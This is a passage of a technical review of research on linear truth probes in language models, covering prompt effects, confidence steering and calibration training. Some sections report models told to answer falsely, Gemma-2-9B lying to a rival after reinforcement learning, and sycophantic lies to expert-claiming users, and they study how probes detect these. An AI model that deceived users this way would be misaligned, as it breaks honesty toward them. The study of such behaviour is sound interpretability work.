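These gains are large partly because the probes did badly on statements alone. Marks and Tegmark got much better results from statements alone on some new topics, but they first subtracted the average hidden state, a step that Zhang and colleagues don't mention. If Zhang and colleagues didn't do this, a misplaced threshold could explain some of their low accuracies, as in the second row of the earlier table.

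A threshold can't explain the change in cosine similarity, though, or a similar gain in AUROC. When Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to the 7-billion-parameter model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, adding a question raised the difference-in-means probe's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.71 under their strictest labelling, but raised the neural network's only from 0.67 to 0.72. These are correctness probes, so the benefit isn't limited to statements that researchers wrote.

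The question also helped some probes work on new sentence structures. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a neural network probe fitted to plain statements was 49% accurate on negated statements without the question and 73% with it. The difference-in-means probe improved only from 49% to 55% on negated statements, but from 49% to 81% on pairs of statements joined by "and".

A question placed after a statement can't make the statement's hidden states clearer, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens. The model must process the statement further as it reads the question, and the probe reads the result at the end. So the hidden states available to a probe during ordinary reading are no clearer.

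### Putting the question first

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* put the question before the statement, where it could affect how the model reads it. The prompt was "Is the following correct?", followed by the statement and then "Answer:". The researchers compared this prompt with the statement alone in four Llama and Gemma chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a logistic probe at the last token in every layer. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

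They used nine sets of statements. Three were about which country a city is in, with plain, negated and paired claims. Three required counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, and three were equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

The question didn't generally make true and false statements easier to separate within a set. Refitted probes were already nearly perfect on the plain, negated and paired city statements, which left little room to improve. On some other sets, the question made truth readable only at a later layer or lowered the best AUROC. For equations with three operations, the probe's AUROC at layer 25 was only 0.59 with the question.

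However, adding the question changed the truth direction. In the early and middle layers, the directions with and without the question had low cosine similarity, and for the city statements they were almost perpendicular. Frozen probes fitted to plain or negated city statements alone did much worse at certain layers when the question was present. On the counting statements, frozen probes did consistently worse with the question than without it. The question affected arithmetic probes less. Several different requests to judge correctness gave closely aligned directions, so the exact wording seems to matter less than whether the prompt asks for a judgement.

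The question also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe fitted to one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the city statements without the question and 1.00 with it. A probe fitted to two-operation equations transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes fitted to the counting statements. No prompt made probes transfer well to the harder counting tasks.

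The two prompts end with different tokens, a full stop for the statement alone and a colon after "Answer". To check whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the colon with a full stop. The truth direction barely changed, so punctuation doesn't explain the difference.

Removing the word "Answer" had a much larger effect. With "Is the following correct?" still in front, the truth direction at the end of the statement was close to the direction for the statement alone, so the question by itself seems to change it little while the model reads the statement. The word "Answer" wasn't enough without the question either. When the researchers kept it but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or a meaningless phrase, the direction moved less than it did with the question, and transfer between tasks was similar to that for statements alone.

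One explanation is that the question and the answer cue together lead the model to compute a verdict, which the probe reads. The same may have happened when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to judge answers. Verdicts on equations and cities could share a direction even if the model represents the two kinds of statement differently while processing them.

### Asking for an answer, a confidence or both

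In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared asking a model to solve a problem, asking it to rate its confidence that it could solve the same problem, and asking it to do both. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics, general knowledge and TruthfulQA. The following results on directions come only from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B.

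They recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt that asked only for a solution, before the model wrote anything, and fitted a linear regression to predict how often the model would answer the question correctly over 50 attempts. This is a form of correctness probe that predicts success on a question rather than judging a particular answer. It explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions (a test R² of 0.55).

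A second regression, using the prompt that asked only for confidence, explained up to 85% of the variation in the confidence the model then stated. Linear probes could therefore read both quantities, but the cosine similarity between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

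The low similarity is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine close to zero. The two probes also used hidden states from different prompts, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that changing the prompt alone can make two directions for the same property almost perpendicular.

Miao and Ungar address the second problem in an appendix, where they fit both probes to the same hidden states. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions left 96–99% of the variation explained by the confidence probe, while removing the confidence directions left 72–96% of the variation explained by the accuracy probe. The strongest correlation between the two sets of directions reached 0.40 in one layer, so the results support a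 real but incomplete separation.

### When the two directions oppose each other

Miao and Ungar also compared directions found by subtracting averages. The confidence direction ran from questions where the model stated low confidence to those with high stated confidence, and the accuracy direction ran from questions it usually got wrong to those it usually got right. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions started near zero and rose to +0.26 in layer 21. When the prompt asked for both confidence and a solution, the similarity was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 in layer 15.

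They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chance of success. But their combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had solved anything. Any interference must have come from reading the request or preparing to respond.

The two prompts also ended differently, the confidence-only one with "Confidence:" and the combined one with instructions for formatting the answer. Without a control for this, it isn't clear how much of the reversal came from asking for two things at once. Subtracting averages also picks up anything else that differs between the groups, such as the length of the problems. The reversal is good evidence that the relationship between the two directions depends on the prompt, but weak evidence about why.

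The timing of the request also matters. Kale asked five open models for their confidence before and after they answered, and fitted correctness probes to the hidden states at the end of each request. After the models answered, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.756 on factual questions, from 0.628 to 0.722 on logic, and from 0.634 to 0.668 on mathematics. Both prompts asked for confidence, so the difference comes from having an answer to judge rather than from the request itself.

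### Steering the stated confidence

Miao and Ungar used the separation between their two probes to correct the stated confidence without retraining the model. They first built a steering vector, a direction added to the hidden states to change what the model writes. They asked each question with 11 versions of the confidence prompt, ranging from warning the model that it is probably wrong to encouraging it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they took the average hidden state in replies with confidence above 75% and subtracted the average in replies with confidence below 25%. They then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing replies to the same question prevents the vector from simply representing easy questions.

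Adding the vector raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered confidence. On mathematics, Mistral-7B's average confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with strong negative steering, and 99% with strong positive steering. A vector built from mathematics problems also changed confidence on other subjects, although its effect on Qwen2.5-7B was small.

The full method then works in four steps:

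1. Use the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering the question correctly.
2. Correct the scale of that estimate using other questions with known accuracy.
3. Look up how strongly to steer the model, on average, to make it state that probability.
4. Ask only for confidence, with that amount of steering, and average 50 replies.

If the probe estimates 40%, for example, the method picks the steering strength that usually makes the model state 40%.

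On mathematics, steering lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These reductions range from about 3-fold to 11-fold, wider than the 4- to 7-fold improvement Miao and Ungar claim. They used labelled questions for steering but not to correct the unsteered confidence, so the comparison favours steering.

The steered confidence is essentially the probe's estimate written out by the model, so the method changes how the model reports that estimate without making it easier to recover.

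### Telling the model to be honest or to lie

An instruction to be truthful may be closer to a calibration prompt than a request to solve a problem is. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" after one of three instructions. A neutral instruction described the model as an AI assistant, a truthful one told it to be honest, and a deceptive one told it to answer incorrectly.

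Llama-3.1-8B labelled 97% of plain statements correctly after either the neutral or the truthful instruction, but only 10% after the deceptive one. The deceptive instruction had less effect on some models. Mistral-7B, for example, still labelled 92% correctly.

For each instruction, the researchers fitted a new probe in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes predicted the label that the instruction called for, which is the opposite of the truth when the model is told to lie. On the simpler statements, they were accurate under all three instructions. Reversing the output of the probe fitted under the lying instruction turns it into a truth probe, so a linear probe could still read the truth of these statements when the model was told to lie.

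Long and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each hidden state as a small number of active features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average features under the truthful and neutral instructions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive instruction changed them much more, particularly in layers 10 to 16. Because these averages combine true and false statements, they show that the instruction changed the hidden states but not whether it moved true and false statements further apart.

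*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) measured the separation between true and false statements more directly. For each layer, it calculated the ratio of the variation between the two groups to the variation within them. An honest prompt gave a higher ratio than deceptive ones in Llama-3.1-8B, with similar trends in Mistral-7B. Deceptive instructions may therefore make true and false statements harder to separate, but the comparison doesn't show that an honest prompt improves on a neutral one. Results from Long and colleagues suggest that telling a model to be honest changes little once it has been asked for a verdict.

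### A probe that learned the wrong label

Instructions to lie expose a problem with how researchers fit probes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. After reinforcement learning, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time.

A probe fitted only to conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on those with the rival, meaning it almost always ranked the secret values in the wrong order. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that training had taught the model to conceal the truth.

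The true value and the answer the model should give are identical in every conversation with the ally, so a probe fitted there can't distinguish them. If it tracks the answer, its readings will be reversed when the model lies. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, which may partly explain its success. Because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may be reading a copy of it instead of anything the model worked out.

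The same ambiguity can make prompt wording appear to change what a probe can read. Jayabahu tested 14 different instructions for the game on Llama-3.1-8B and refitted a probe to the ally conversations for each one. The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a single frozen probe, fitted under another instruction, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one instruction, both probes scored perfectly on new ally conversations, but on rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

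Frozen probes can also do worse than refitted ones. In a version of the game where the model had to work out the secret value from a comparison, frozen probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both before attributing a difference to the model's representations.

### What a request for calibration might do

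In one of their 11 confidence prompts, Miao and Ungar explicitly asked the model to be calibrated. They told it that its confidence should match its probability of being correct, so that a confidence of 30 means being right about 30% of the time. They combined the replies with those from the other prompts to build the steering vector, and didn't report how this prompt affected either probe. The prompt was also about the model's chance of solving a problem, not the truth of a statement.

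Evidence from other prompts suggests that the result of mishajw's experiment would depend on what the probability prompt is compared with. A prompt that asks for a probability also asks the model to judge the statement, so it might well help a probe generalise better than the statement alone would, as asking whether the statement was correct did for Zhang and colleagues. That improvement wouldn't show that calibration played any part. A prompt that asks for a plain true-or-false verdict would be a better baseline, and the small difference between truthful and neutral instructions suggests that any gain over that baseline could be modest.

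In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, worked examples helped mostly by moving the model's threshold for answering "YES". They could improve stated probabilities in the same way, without making true and false statements easier to separate. An experiment to isolate the effect of calibration would need to use the same example statements in both prompts, with probabilities in one and plain verdicts in the other.

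The experiment would also need statements that the model misjudges. On easy statements, the model's judgment usually matches the truth, so a better probe could be detecting either one.

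## How could training sharpen a truth representation, and how would one tell?

Calibration training changes a model's weights, so it could give the model a clearer representation of truth than any prompt could produce with the original weights. A better Brier score wouldn't show that this had happened, because the score can improve in at least three ways and only one of them fits the commenter's conjecture.

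If training sharpens a truth representation, it widens the differences between the hidden states of true and false statements, or makes those differences more similar across topics. A truth probe should then work better on statements the model didn't write, in text that doesn't mention confidence.

On the readout-only account, the model already represented the differences internally before training, and it learns only to express them as better probabilities. Its stated confidence should become as informative as a probe's output was before training, while the probe should not improve.

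On the substitution account, the model bases its confidence on something that correlates with being right, such as how easy a question looks or how consistently it gives the same answer. For example, when Steyvers and colleagues trained a model to state its raw output consistency, it got better at ranking its answers without any information about which ones were true. A correctness probe might also improve, because it can use the same proxy, but a truth probe shouldn't. The stated confidence should fail wherever the proxy does, as when a model consistently repeats a misconception.

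All three could happen in the same model.

### How a score on confidence reaches the hidden states

The argument for sharpening starts from how a model writes its confidence. In the simplest case, the model answers a question and then writes "yes" or "no" to indicate whether its answer is right. Its last step multiplies the final hidden state h by one vector per token, so the score for "yes" is u₁ · h and the score for "no" is u₀ · h. If these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is

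p = σ(d · h), where d = u₁ − u₀

This is the same formula as for a logistic probe with direction d. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reduce the Brier penalty (p − y)², training adjusts the weights so that h moves by an amount proportional to

(y − p) p(1 − p) d

Right answers therefore push the hidden state along d, and wrong answers push it the other way.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but always gives "yes" a probability of 90%. Right answers push its confidence up with a total strength of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and wrong answers push it down with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so training lowers its confidence on every question. Once p reaches 60%, the two pushes are 0.24 each and cancel on average. The model can then reduce the penalty only by giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, which requires some feature that distinguishes them. This is the resolution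 part of the Brier score, and it rewards the model for putting the information it has about each question into a form that a linear map can read.

But the argument applies only to the model's own answers, at the final layer and at the token where the model is about to write its confidence, so it guarantees very little about truth in general. A correctness probe fitted there can always do at least as well as the stated confidence, because it could use d as its direction. If training improves the confidence enough, the probe must also do well under any of the three accounts.

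The commenter's conjecture holds only if training also changes the hidden states the model computes while reading ordinary statements. It might, because training adjusts earlier layers too, and strengthening a truth feature the model already uses could be an efficient way to improve its confidence. But adjusting only the later layers could work just as well.

### A truth direction from scratch

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* gives the clearest example of a training objective creating a truth direction. Each training example in its toy world consists of two facts that are either both true or both random. The one-layer model adds the average contribution of the tokens so far to the current token's hidden state, then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a fixed length.

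Suppose the model has learned that Paris goes with France and Tokyo with Japan. When it reads a country, it adds the expected city and subtracts the country, and when it reads a city, it does the reverse.

| Text | From the country | From the city | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | Paris − France | France − Paris | 0 |
| France, Tokyo | Paris − France | Japan − Tokyo | Paris − France + Japan − Tokyo |

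The contributions cancel when the pair is true and leave four terms when it is false. Two other terms are always present, one for the city itself and one for its position in the text. If every term has length 1, the hidden state at the city has length √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one. Rescaling both hidden states to length 1 shrinks the position term to 0.71 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false one. A linear probe can then detect truth from the position term alone, although position has nothing to do with truth.

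Before the rescaling, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. Each word contributes the same amount to the hidden state whatever it is paired with, so the hidden states for "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" add up to the same total as those for "France, Tokyo" and "Japan, Paris". Because the totals are equal, a linear score can't be higher for both true pairs than for both false ones.

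The rescaling also controls the model's confidence. After a true pair, it increases the score of the next subject's correct attribute, so the model predicts that attribute more strongly. After a false pair, that score is smaller and equals the score of the attribute that belonged to the first subject.

The reward for this comes entirely from better discrimination. Let ρ be the share of truthful examples. A model that ignores whether the first fact was true can still be perfectly calibrated by giving the expected second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that detects truthfulness gives it nearly 100% after a true fact and almost nothing after a false one, which is also calibrated. With many possible attributes, the second model's average logarithmic score is better by

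−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example. That is 1 bit if half of the examples are truthful and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even the smaller gain was enough for a truth direction to form. In a version where the researchers trained all the weights, with 512 subjects and 99% truthful examples, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples. It took longer to appear when more of the examples were truthful, and in this version it never appeared when all of them were.

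Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Llama-3-8B was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a statement correctly when the sentences before it were false rather than true. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding text was true rose from 0.47 at step 1,000 of pretraining to 0.83 at the end. But it rose gradually, while the model was still memorising facts, and the researchers found no sign that layer normalisation was responsible. They present the toy mechanism as one possibility among several.

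The toy model also depends on false statements occurring together. The researchers found that two events labelled false appeared in the same news article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels mark events that an article says did not happen, so the finding is weak evidence that false statements occur together.

The toy model supports the first step of the commenter's reasoning, since a proper score on uncertain predictions can produce a linear truth direction without any truth labels. But the mechanism detects mismatches between what the model has memorised and what the text states, which suggests a difficulty for training on a model's own answers. An answer given from memory usually matches that memory even if both are wrong, so there may be no mismatch to detect. Asking for a probability for every option, as the commenter did, would at least make the model assess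 statements that conflict with its memory.

### What post-training does to truth probes

Ordinary post-training doesn't seem to make truth consistently easier to read. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. On statements about diverse facts, the truth probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95 in the base models. After post-training, the AUROC rose slightly in three models and fell slightly in the other three. In most of the base models, the model's own true-or-false verdicts were already nearly as good as the probes, so training had little unused information to bring out.

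Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gave a very different result in two of the models. The table shows AUROCs before and after supervised fine-tuning, converted from Laubrock's d′ values. d′ is the distance between the scores of two groups, in standard deviations.

| Source of the judgement | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Apertus, base | Apertus, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
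| The model's verdict | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Probe fitted to negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe fitted to plain statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The first two rows fit the readout-only account. The hidden states already separated true from false negated statements perfectly, and fine-tuning taught the models to use that information. The third row looks more like sharpening, because the truth direction became more general. A probe fitted to plain statements in the base models ranked the negated ones mostly backwards, but a new probe fitted the same way after fine-tuning ranked them mostly correctly.

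These probes read the last token of a prompt that asked for a verdict, so they could have detected the verdict instead of a change in how the model represents the statement. Laubrock tested this by copying hidden states from the fine-tuned model into the base model at selected tokens. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's hidden states at layer 12 of 32 produced 82% of the improvement in the base model's verdicts, and 75% when the question came after the statement, so the model could not have been preparing a verdict as it read. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents negated statements. In Apertus, the same procedure produced at most 23% of the improvement, and none when the question came last. Most of the change in Apertus was in the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

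Fine-tuning can therefore sharpen a truth representation, at least for statements that the base model handles badly. Neither model was trained for calibration, but the fine-tuning data for both included thousands of requests to judge statements true or false.

Post-training can also make truth directions less general. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether probes fitted to ordinary kinds of truth, including empirical facts and logical inferences, could detect sycophantic lies, in which a model changed its answer to a science or mathematics question because a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

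A probe fitted to all the data could still find a general direction in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but probes fitted to ordinary truths had become worse at finding it. If calibration training had a similar effect, a probe fitted to simple facts could become worse at detecting truth, even though the hidden states still contained the information.

### A large gain for a different kind of information

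Supervised fine-tuning also greatly increased probe accuracy in a study of how models track assigned tasks, rather than truth. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo-2-7B prompts that assigned a task to each of several entities, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. They used a probe to try to read the right task from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

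| Stage | Probe accuracy | Wrong answers out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 78.7% | 194 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.3% | 58 |
| Preference optimisation | Little further change | 49 |
| Reinforcement learning | Little further change | 48 |

Supervised fine-tuning made this information much easier to read, and the model's answers improved too. But every correct answer was written in the prompt, so the model only had to keep track of the pairs. A model could get better at this without representing more clearly whether a statement about the world is true. Also, the materials needed to reproduce the comparison aren't public.

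A related experiment by Ravulapalli and Chadha is more useful for designing a test. They followed a model in the Olmo 3 family through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, but the accuracy of probes refitted along the way fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe.

A probe can beat the model's answers even when the model's output contains the same information, as Villuri and colleagues' repaired threshold showed. To tell whether the readout is at fault, researchers would need to compare the probe with a classifier fitted to the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B's errors at the end of pretraining and detected no advantage for the hidden states, although the test was small.

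### When a probe detects the training itself

Fine-tuning can also produce near-perfect probe results that have little to do with truth. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one to answer TruthfulQA questions correctly and the other to give plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the "honest" and "dishonest" hidden states with AUROCs of at least 0.9997, compared with 0.72 to 0.84 when the same procedure was applied to the original models.

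The two sets of hidden states came from differently trained copies of the model, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the copy, even if training hadn't sharpened a truth representation. Zolfaghari tested this by fine-tuning two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell those apart too, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more from the first layer. Any weight change leaves a trace in the hidden states, and the trace can be present whatever the text is about. It could therefore also explain why the original probes scored 0.99 or more on MMLU questions in four of the five models.

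The direction that distinguished the unrelated copies had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the "honesty" direction. This is only weak evidence that the probes had found more than a trace of fine-tuning, because unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular anyway. The original probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions. This is hard to reconcile with their success on MMLU, whose questions differ from the training questions far more than the reworded ones do. Zolfaghari concludes that the increase in separability doesn't establish a stronger representation of honesty.

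Shuffling the probe's labels didn't reveal the problem. It brought the AUROC down to about 0.5, as it should, but this only shows that the probe hadn't memorised noise. The copies were still easy to tell apart. An experiment on calibration should fit and test a probe within one model at a time, so that true and false statements pass through the same weights, and then compare the AUROCs across models.

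### When training picks up the wrong cue

Laubrock also ran a controlled training experiment, which is a good model for testing substitution. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. All the runs fine-tuned OLMo 2 on the same 20,000 conversations, and some added about 2,000 judgements of news articles, labelled either correctly or at random. The table shows approximate AUROCs for the fine-tuned models' own judgements, converted from d′ values averaged over three random seeds.

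| Texts judged | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Local newspaper segments | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Chat messages | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' judgements of most texts but made their judgements of chat messages worse than guessing. The features that distinguish AI-written news from human-written news indicate the opposite for chats. The hidden states still contained the information needed to classify chats, since a probe fitted to them had an AUROC of about 0.82 in the trained models, compared with 0.84 in the base model.

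Laubrock traced the failure to a direction that existed before training. A probe fitted to news articles in the base model predicted how the trained models would judge individual chats, with a rank correlation of 0.68. After training on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. So training had changed the readout, as the readout-only account predicts, but the new readout relied on a cue that works for only one kind of text. Calibration training could do the same if it taught a model to base its confidence on the difficulty of trivia questions.

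The results with random labels also show why a changed hidden state isn't enough to establish that training sharpened a representation. Laubrock applied probes fitted in the base model to the trained models, and vice versa. At the tokens of the text itself, these probes worked almost as well as refitted ones. In the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, they lost 2.09 units of d′ on the newspaper segments after training on correct labels. They also lost 0.86 after training on random labels, which had taught the model nothing about authorship, compared with 0.22 when no judgements were added.

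### A test for calibration training

These results suggest an experiment that trains several copies of one model on the same questions, in the same format and for the same number of steps, and varies only the reward.

1. The calibration run rewards right answers and subtracts the Brier penalty on stated confidence.
2. The accuracy-only run has the model state its confidence too, but rewards only right answers.
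3. The shuffled run keeps the reward for right answers but scores each confidence against the outcome of a randomly chosen question. The best the model can do is state its overall accuracy every time.
4. The proxy run shuffles outcomes only among questions of similar difficulty and output consistency. Those two clues still predict the shuffled outcomes, but nothing else about an individual question does.

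If the truth probes improve equally in the first two runs, learning to answer questions is enough to explain the gain. If they improve equally in the first and third, practice with the format could explain it. If the proxy run matches the calibration run's gain in stated confidence, the model may have needed only the proxies for that gain.

The main measurement would apply a truth probe at the end of each human-written statement, before any question or request for confidence. The statements should cover several datasets, including negated and reworded sentences, with some reserved for testing transfer. They must also be hard enough that probe scores can improve. In Laubrock's experiments, many probes already had the highest score the test could measure, and simple statements about cities would have the same problem.

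Researchers should test both a frozen probe from the original model and a probe refitted in each trained model. If both improve, training has probably strengthened a direction that already existed. If only the refitted probe improves, truth may be easier to detect, but along a different direction. If only the frozen probe gets worse, that would mean only that the direction had moved, as with prompts.

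Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to measure such a move. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares two directions v and w using

vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This gives little weight to dimensions in which the hidden states barely vary. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

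The next table shows how the results could favour each account. All the numbers are hypothetical AUROCs, and the proxy in the last column is question difficulty.

| Measure | Before training | Sharpening | Readout only | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence, among answers to the same question | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Refitted correctness probe | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
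| Refitted truth probe, new datasets | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Frozen truth probe, new datasets | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Stated confidence improves equally under all three accounts, and the correctness probe can't distinguish sharpening from substitution. The second row can help because question difficulty is the same for every answer to a question, so that proxy can't rank a right answer above a wrong one. Output consistency can still produce such a ranking, since a model's most common answer is more often right than its rarer ones. Detecting output consistency as a proxy therefore requires questions on which the most common answer is wrong.

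The models being compared must also be equally accurate. A model that has learned more facts should have a better truth probe for that reason alone, and a change in accuracy also changes the labels for a correctness probe. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout training, choose ones with the same accuracy from each run, and compare them only on facts that they all get right or all get wrong.

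One training run per reward wouldn't be enough, because results vary with the random seed. If a probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, the difference in mean AUROC between two rewards with three seeds each has a standard error of about 0.008. With so few seeds, the difference would have to exceed about 0.023 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Ten seeds each would lower that threshold to about 0.009.

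If the truth probes did improve, researchers could test whether the change affects what a model says by copying hidden states between models, as Laubrock did. They would copy only a statement's hidden states from the calibrated model into the original one, then ask the original model how likely the statement is to be true. If training sharpened the truth representation, the original model's probabilities should get better at separating true statements from false ones. If training changed only the readout, those probabilities should stay about the same, because the copied hidden states would be no more informative than the original model's own.

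## What does calibration training change inside the model?

Four studies come close to this experiment by training models to estimate whether their own answers were right. Each offers some evidence about what the training changed, but none tested a truth probe on ordinary statements, so they bear on the commenter's conjecture only indirectly.

### Frozen hidden states against trained ones

On the readout-only account, the original model's hidden states already contain the information that calibration training brings out. One test is to fit a classifier to a frozen model's hidden states, then see whether training the model's weights too improves the results.

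Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, made this comparison with Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. They graded the models' answers to questions from 16 datasets, then used about 20,000 examples to train three estimators of whether an answer is right:

- The probe is a small neural network that takes the last layer's hidden state after the question and answer. The language model stays frozen.
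- The LoRA estimator uses the same network but also adapts the language model's weights.
- The LoRA-and-prompt estimator asks the adapted model whether the answer is correct and uses the probabilities of two tokens that stand for "no" and "yes".

They tested the estimators on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, in both its usual multiple-choice form and an open-ended form without the options. On multiple-choice questions, estimators that used only the frozen hidden states beat methods that need no training, such as stated confidence. On open-ended questions, good results required adapting the weights. A probe trained on multiple-choice answers transferred poorly to open-ended ones. The LoRA-and-prompt estimator, trained on the same multiple-choice answers, did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended answers.

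This counts against the strictest version of the readout-only account, in which a new classifier on the old hidden states would recover everything that training achieves. But it doesn't show that the adapted models formed a clearer estimate of correctness, because the probe used only the last layer. Truth is usually easiest to read in the middle layers, while the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token. LoRA may have helped by carrying existing information from the middle of the network to the end. Fitting probes at every layer of the frozen model would have tested this.

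The labels for open-ended answers were also noisier. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded these answers, and in a check on five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

Kapoor and colleagues penalised the adapted models for changing their predictions of the answer text. Without this penalty, average ECE rose from 10.8% to 29.9%, but AUROC barely changed (70.2% compared with 71.6%). The penalty therefore affected the scale of the probabilities much more than their ranking. The method uses the original weights to answer and the adapted weights to rate the answer, so if the adapters sharpened anything, they did so only during rating, and the model's hidden states during ordinary use stayed the same.

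Training Llama-3.1-8B with ConfTuner raised the average AUROC of its stated confidence across five datasets from 0.592 to 0.674, but this was only slightly better than a classifier trained on the original model's final hidden states. Much of the gain could therefore have come from having labels, without any change to the hidden states.

Li and colleagues also asked the trained model to express its uncertainty in ordinary sentences, such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and had GPT-4o convert the sentences to percentages. These percentages had an average AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.624 for the untrained model. Training on percentages had also improved the confidence the model expressed in words, so it must have changed something that both kinds of report depend on. It may have improved the model's internal estimate, or strengthened the connection between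 an existing estimate and anything the model writes about its confidence.

### Inside a model trained with a Brier reward

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used RLCR's reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, then looked for changes inside it. The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, shows what the model would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

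| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 86.9% | 40.3% |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Brier score with constant confidence | 0.226 | 0.230 |

Before training, the model's Brier score was about the same as if it had stated 87% confidence after every answer. Most of the improvement came from lowering its average confidence to match its accuracy. The trained model also scored 0.064 better than it would have with a constant confidence, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On a set of 500 questions, the correlation between stated confidence and how often the model's sampled answers were right rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

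The reported ECE before training must be too low, at least if it counts the same answers as correct as the accuracy figure does. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which was 52 percentage points. The paper also gives two sets of ECE values for what appear to be the same 500 questions, with a fall from 0.357 to 0.036 in one table and from 0.647 to 0.133 in another. Perhaps partly correct answers get credit in one table, but calibration improved greatly in both.

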